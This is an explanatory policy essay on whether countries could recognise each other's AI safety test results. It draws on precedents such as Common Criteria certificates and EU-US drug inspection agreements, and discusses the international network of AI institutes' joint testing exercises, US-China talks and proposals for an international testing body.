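Countries rarely treat a foreign standard as equivalent unless it is very close to their own. The European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* explains that the EU's agreement with Israel depends on aligned laws and institutions. Israel aligned its own with the EU's, as the smaller partner usually does.

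Trade law mildly encourages recognition. If AI models count as goods, Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. A country could still reject another country's test of a model, but it should have a reason beyond the tester's nationality.

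### Certificates for security products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries take part in an arrangement to recognize these certificates. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists the United States, Japan, India and Ethiopia, but not China.

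A country can join Common Criteria only to accept other members' certificates. If it also wants to issue them, experts from other members must check its work. Under Common Criteria's *Operating Procedures* (2004), these experts read the national scheme's documents and then visit it for two weeks. They review at least two product evaluations and can interview the people who certified the products. Poland's scheme passed this check in February 2023 and became the 17th that can issue certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, and another has joined since. New Zealand gave up its right to issue certificates in 2022 because it was doing little of the work in its joint scheme with Australia, but it still accepts other members' certificates.

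The main exclusion is for more thorough evaluations. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, and members generally have to recognise certificates only up to level 2, according to Corsec's *Two New Countries Join CCRA*. The arrangement's text, published by Common Criteria, also lets members refuse a certificate for a particular use, such as protecting classified information. If members lose trust in a national scheme, they can reassess it and stop recognising its certificates.

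Governments recognise each other's routine evaluations but keep control of the most sensitive ones. AI testing could easily develop the same way. A country might accept a foreign score on a public hacking benchmark years before it accepts a foreign finding that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, even though that finding matters far more in deciding whether to release the model.

### Inspections of drug factories

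The EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can rely on an Irish inspector's report on a factory in Cork instead of sending its own staff, but it still decides for itself whether the medicine is safe and effective. The equivalent for AI would be for a country to accept that a foreign institute had run its tests competently, and then make its own decision about the model.

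The EU and the FDA each assessed the other's inspectors before relying on them. USTR's *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* required the EU to decide whether the FDA was "equivalent" and the FDA to decide whether each European authority was "capable". The two sides signed their first agreement in 1998 but, as the FDA acknowledges, never fully implemented its section on medicines. A new version took effect in November 2017, and the FDA then approved the European authorities in stages. It approved Germany on June 26, 2019, and Slovakia, the last country, on July 11, 21 years after the original signing (EMA, 2023).

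The agreement did not cover veterinary medicines until May 2023, and FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists only 18 of the 27 EU countries as approved for them. The agreement still excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. Since October 2025, European regulators have been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world, but this is voluntary (GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026)), and regulators decide case by case (EMA, 2026).

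Either side can reassess an authority it has already approved. *MRA*, an article on a trade website, points out that either side can also send its own inspectors to a factory despite the agreement. This second option would be valuable in AI because B could repeat a single test it doubted without accusing A's whole institute of incompetence.

### How far the AI institutes have come

Ten members founded an international network of AI institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), it was meant to promote "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, though the founding statement set no specific goals. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and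 Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

Institutes' scores for the same model differed in the network's first joint exercise, as they later did for GLM-5.2. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a set of school maths problems. Singapore initially reported a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes compared their code and found differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in how long an answer could be. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

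On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% in Britain to 82.7% in the United States. The model scored higher in the American test because the testers had written more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step; this time there was no error to fix. A government that received only one of these scores could not have known that another institute's differed by nine points.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, tested safeguards in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults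 in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The published success rates may therefore be too low, although more capable models could probably have worked around the faults.

These exercises were meant to improve methods, and the later two reports don't show which model got which result, so nobody could have used them to approve a model. The United States isn't on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

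The NAAIMES network published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide covers choosing tests, recording settings and finding errors, but not tests of safeguards and agents or studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which a regulator would need to know to turn a score into a decision. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that other people should be able to repeat an evaluation but haven't agreed how far to standardise the reports.

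Britain and the United States work together more closely than the network as a whole. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum promising a "shared approach to model evaluations" and at least one joint test, Pinsent Masons reported. The reported commitments concerned methods and research, and didn't oblige either government to act on the other's findings. The two countries have since tested several models together, including Kimi K3.

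The EU's AI Office also takes part, and was one of three members to run the hacking tests in the third exercise (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). Its position is awkward because it can also fine developers. OpenAI, for example, might voluntarily show UK AISI an unreleased model, but would probably be more careful if the results went straight to the AI Office. *Looking ahead* (2025), a set of Oxford proposals, suggests that the two bodies align their methods for setting risk thresholds so that they could recognise each other's measurements. It also warns against passing on companies' proprietary information.

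### Does a foreign result have any legal force?

A foreign institute's test results can influence a regulator, but no published agreement appears to require the regulator to accept them. For example, an American developer could include CAISI's findings in the documents it gives the AI Office, which could decide how much weight to give them. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover general-purpose models.

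Recent agreements between governments avoid legal commitments. Britain and Norway agreed on November 12, 2026 to share good practice on testing, but their statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law" (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Most countries also have no testing requirement that a foreign certificate could satisfy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Canada's plan to expand its AI safety institute and Singapore's proposal for baseline safety tests impose no duties on developers. Singapore may eventually accredit testers, which would be a useful start.

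Some of the groundwork already exists outside AI. National accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, and many accept each other's accreditations under a worldwide arrangement called ILAC. The AI governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of such an arrangement as part of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation. Accreditation could assure Canada that a Korean laboratory follows sound procedures, but the two governments would still have to decide what the laboratory should test and what counts as a pass.

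### A model approved in A and offered in B

Suppose that a developer in country A wants to offer its model in country B. A's institute has given the model a hacking test scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. It scored 42. A allows scores up to 50, so it approved the model, but B allows only 35. B would need the following information before it could use A's work:

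| Subject | What B must know | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The hash of the weights A tested, and whether anyone has compressed them since | B's users get a version that A never tested |
| Safeguards | Whether the filters were on, and whether the same filters will run in B | A tested a filtered service, but a company in B hosts the bare weights |
| Test method | The tools, instructions, number of attempts and limits on length, with the logs | A wrong setting hid an ability, as in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 |
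| Language | Which languages A used, and who judged the answers | The safeguards are weaker in B's language |
| Later modifications | Every change since the test, and which changes require a new one | An update or adapter removes the model's refusals |
| Threshold | The score and its margin of error | A's limit is looser than B's |

A small difference in how well safeguards work across languages can matter a lot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. If a model handled 95% of harmful requests acceptably in English and 83% in Swahili, it would fail 17% of the time in Swahili instead of 5%, so a Kenyan user who wanted to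 cause harm would succeed more than three times as often by asking in Swahili.

Both countries need to agree in advance on how to treat a model that is modified after testing. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, and a manufacturer can extend it after a minor change by explaining why the change doesn't affect security. The country accepting the other's test results could accept a similar explanation for a new user interface or a stricter filter. Further training should normally require a new test, or at least a repeat of the tests whose results it could plausibly change.

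If A sent only a certificate, B would admit a model that breaks B's rule. If A sent the score, B could see that 42 is above its limit of 35. B should still allow for differences between testers, since the network's members differed by up to nine points on one test. Laboratories that check measuring instruments do this with a "guard band", a margin on either side of the limit within which they don't trust a single result. With a margin of ten points on either side, B would accept any model that scored below 25 in A, refuse any that scored above 45, and repeat the test for those in between.

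B would therefore retest this model, but only for hacking. If the new score was 38, B could refuse the model or allow only a hosted version with extra filters. Either decision would have little effect if A had already allowed the developer to publish the weights, so B could accept A's test results only on the condition that A tells B before approving the publication of any model that exceeds B's limit.

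If ten countries accepted each other's certificates, a developer could apply to whichever had the loosest passing threshold. To prevent this, the countries would need to agree on a minimum standard, or exchange scores and let each government apply its own threshold.

### Why governments may hesitate

Some of the most important tests are secret. Publishing questions about making a virus, for example, could help someone make one. Canada's institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). A country accepting the results would then have to trust a test it couldn't read. Britain could follow the Common Criteria approach and send a few security-cleared experts to watch CAISI run two evaluations from start to finish.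 This could work between close allies, but Kenya or Brazil would find it much harder to arrange, and the NSA may be unwilling to share its classified hacking threshold even with allies.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. A's institute may have examined unreleased weights under a promise of confidentiality, and the developer may not want B's government to see the details. Drug regulators had the same problem, and in August 2017, shortly before their new agreement took effect, the FDA and the EU signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. AI institutes could ask developers for permission to share confidential details before testing starts, when a developer that wants to enter B's market has good reason to agree.

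Institutes also have very different resources. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the network's three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so money can't be the only reason, and both may have chosen other work. But if one country runs tests and another doesn't, only the first would have results for the other to accept.

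Even friendly countries compete, so A's government may want its own company to succeed abroad, and its institute may feel some pressure to finish quickly or describe a worrying result mildly. Publishing the scores would help counter this pressure, as would B's right to repeat any test. Competition may also lead governments to cooperate if their companies ask them to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers would prefer institutes to harmonise their tests, and that institutes could specialise, with one focusing on biology and another on how models work internally.

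### China and the September talks

China doesn't belong to the network, and its talks with the United States haven't led to either country accepting the other's test results. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi then visited Washington, and on September 26 both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

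Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Neither the US nor China announced joint tests or any plan to recognise the other's tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The U.S.-China talks may still address testing. Bessent said on November 10 that they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

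Access to each other's models would help China more than the United States, and American companies would have more to lose by granting it. The United States can already download Kimi K3 and test it without asking anyone, but China can't download the weights of Claude or GPT-6. American officials would also gain little from recognising China's compulsory tests, which mostly concern political and other content.

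*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to test models without human inspectors, who might steal secrets. Two countries could jointly build an AI system that tests each side's models in a data centre both trust and reports only the results. Because both would have designed the system, each could check that it contained no hidden way to leak information. However, the paper acknowledges that existing tests are only partly adequate for measuring abilities and much worse at predicting behaviour.

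### Proposals for an international testing body

Just Security favours a neutral agency whose assessments all governments would accept. It proposed that the United States use the September talks to invite China to help build the agency, but this evidently didn't happen. A single agency would save developers from repeating tests, and a Chinese company might trust it more than CAISI. It could also hire specialists whom small countries couldn't afford.

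Supporters often compare such a body with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the network of institutes as a step towards something similar. The comparison is useful, but IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, whose dangers physicists have understood for decades, while AI testers still disagree about scores. The IAEA also relies on governments to let its inspectors in and act on their findings. An AI agency would have the same weakness, and would have to protect unreleased models and weapons-related test questions from its members' intelligence services.

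Before all of this is settled, an agency could start by testing models whose weights are already public, publishing the scores and leaving each government to set its own limits. This would avoid most disputes over secrets and sovereignty and cover many of the foreign models that are hardest to control, but the tests would come after release.

Finland and Norway have gathered more political support for an international institution, though their plan is less specific. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, 2026, they ask companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore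 creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

The call was first signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The leaders of the United States and China did not originally sign, nor did those of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which all belong to the network of institutes. The call doesn't ask countries to recognise each other's results, and "verification" could mean either running tests or checking that somebody else has run them. Norway will at least be able to keep working on the subject, because it has made the safety of advanced AI its main priority for chairing Nordic-Baltic digital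 cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

### Should smaller countries rely on others' tests?

Iceland has about 400,000 people and could hardly staff an institute with experts on viruses, hacking and machine learning. Even if it could, OpenAI might not think its market worth the trouble of granting early access. Accepting British or EU results would give Iceland better evidence sooner and free its few specialists to work on problems that foreign testers overlook. This argument is strong for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus.

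The objection is that a country that accepts another country's test results also accepts its idea of what is dangerous. Adan and colleagues describe this happening to Kenya inside the network. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise and translated material into Swahili. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The records don't prove that Kenya's limited role caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little control over the scoring.

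Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of a joint exercise, get direct access to the models and be free to publish its own findings. They also want funding that lasts longer than a single project, because all twelve African evaluation projects they studied ran on temporary resources.

A smaller country could divide the work by type of risk. Kenya, for example, might accept British test results on biological weapons but run its own tests for mobile-money fraud in Swahili, which a tester in London would be less likely to think of. Such local tests need less secrecy and fewer rare specialists, and other Swahili-speaking countries could use the results.

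Relying on another country's tests is also risky because that country can make mistakes. Indonesia and Ethiopia, like most countries, depended heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After crashes in both countries killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator made its own test flights before letting it fly again. A country that recognises foreign AI tests would need a few people who can read the reports critically, and a law that lets them suspend an approval without waiting for the country that issued it.
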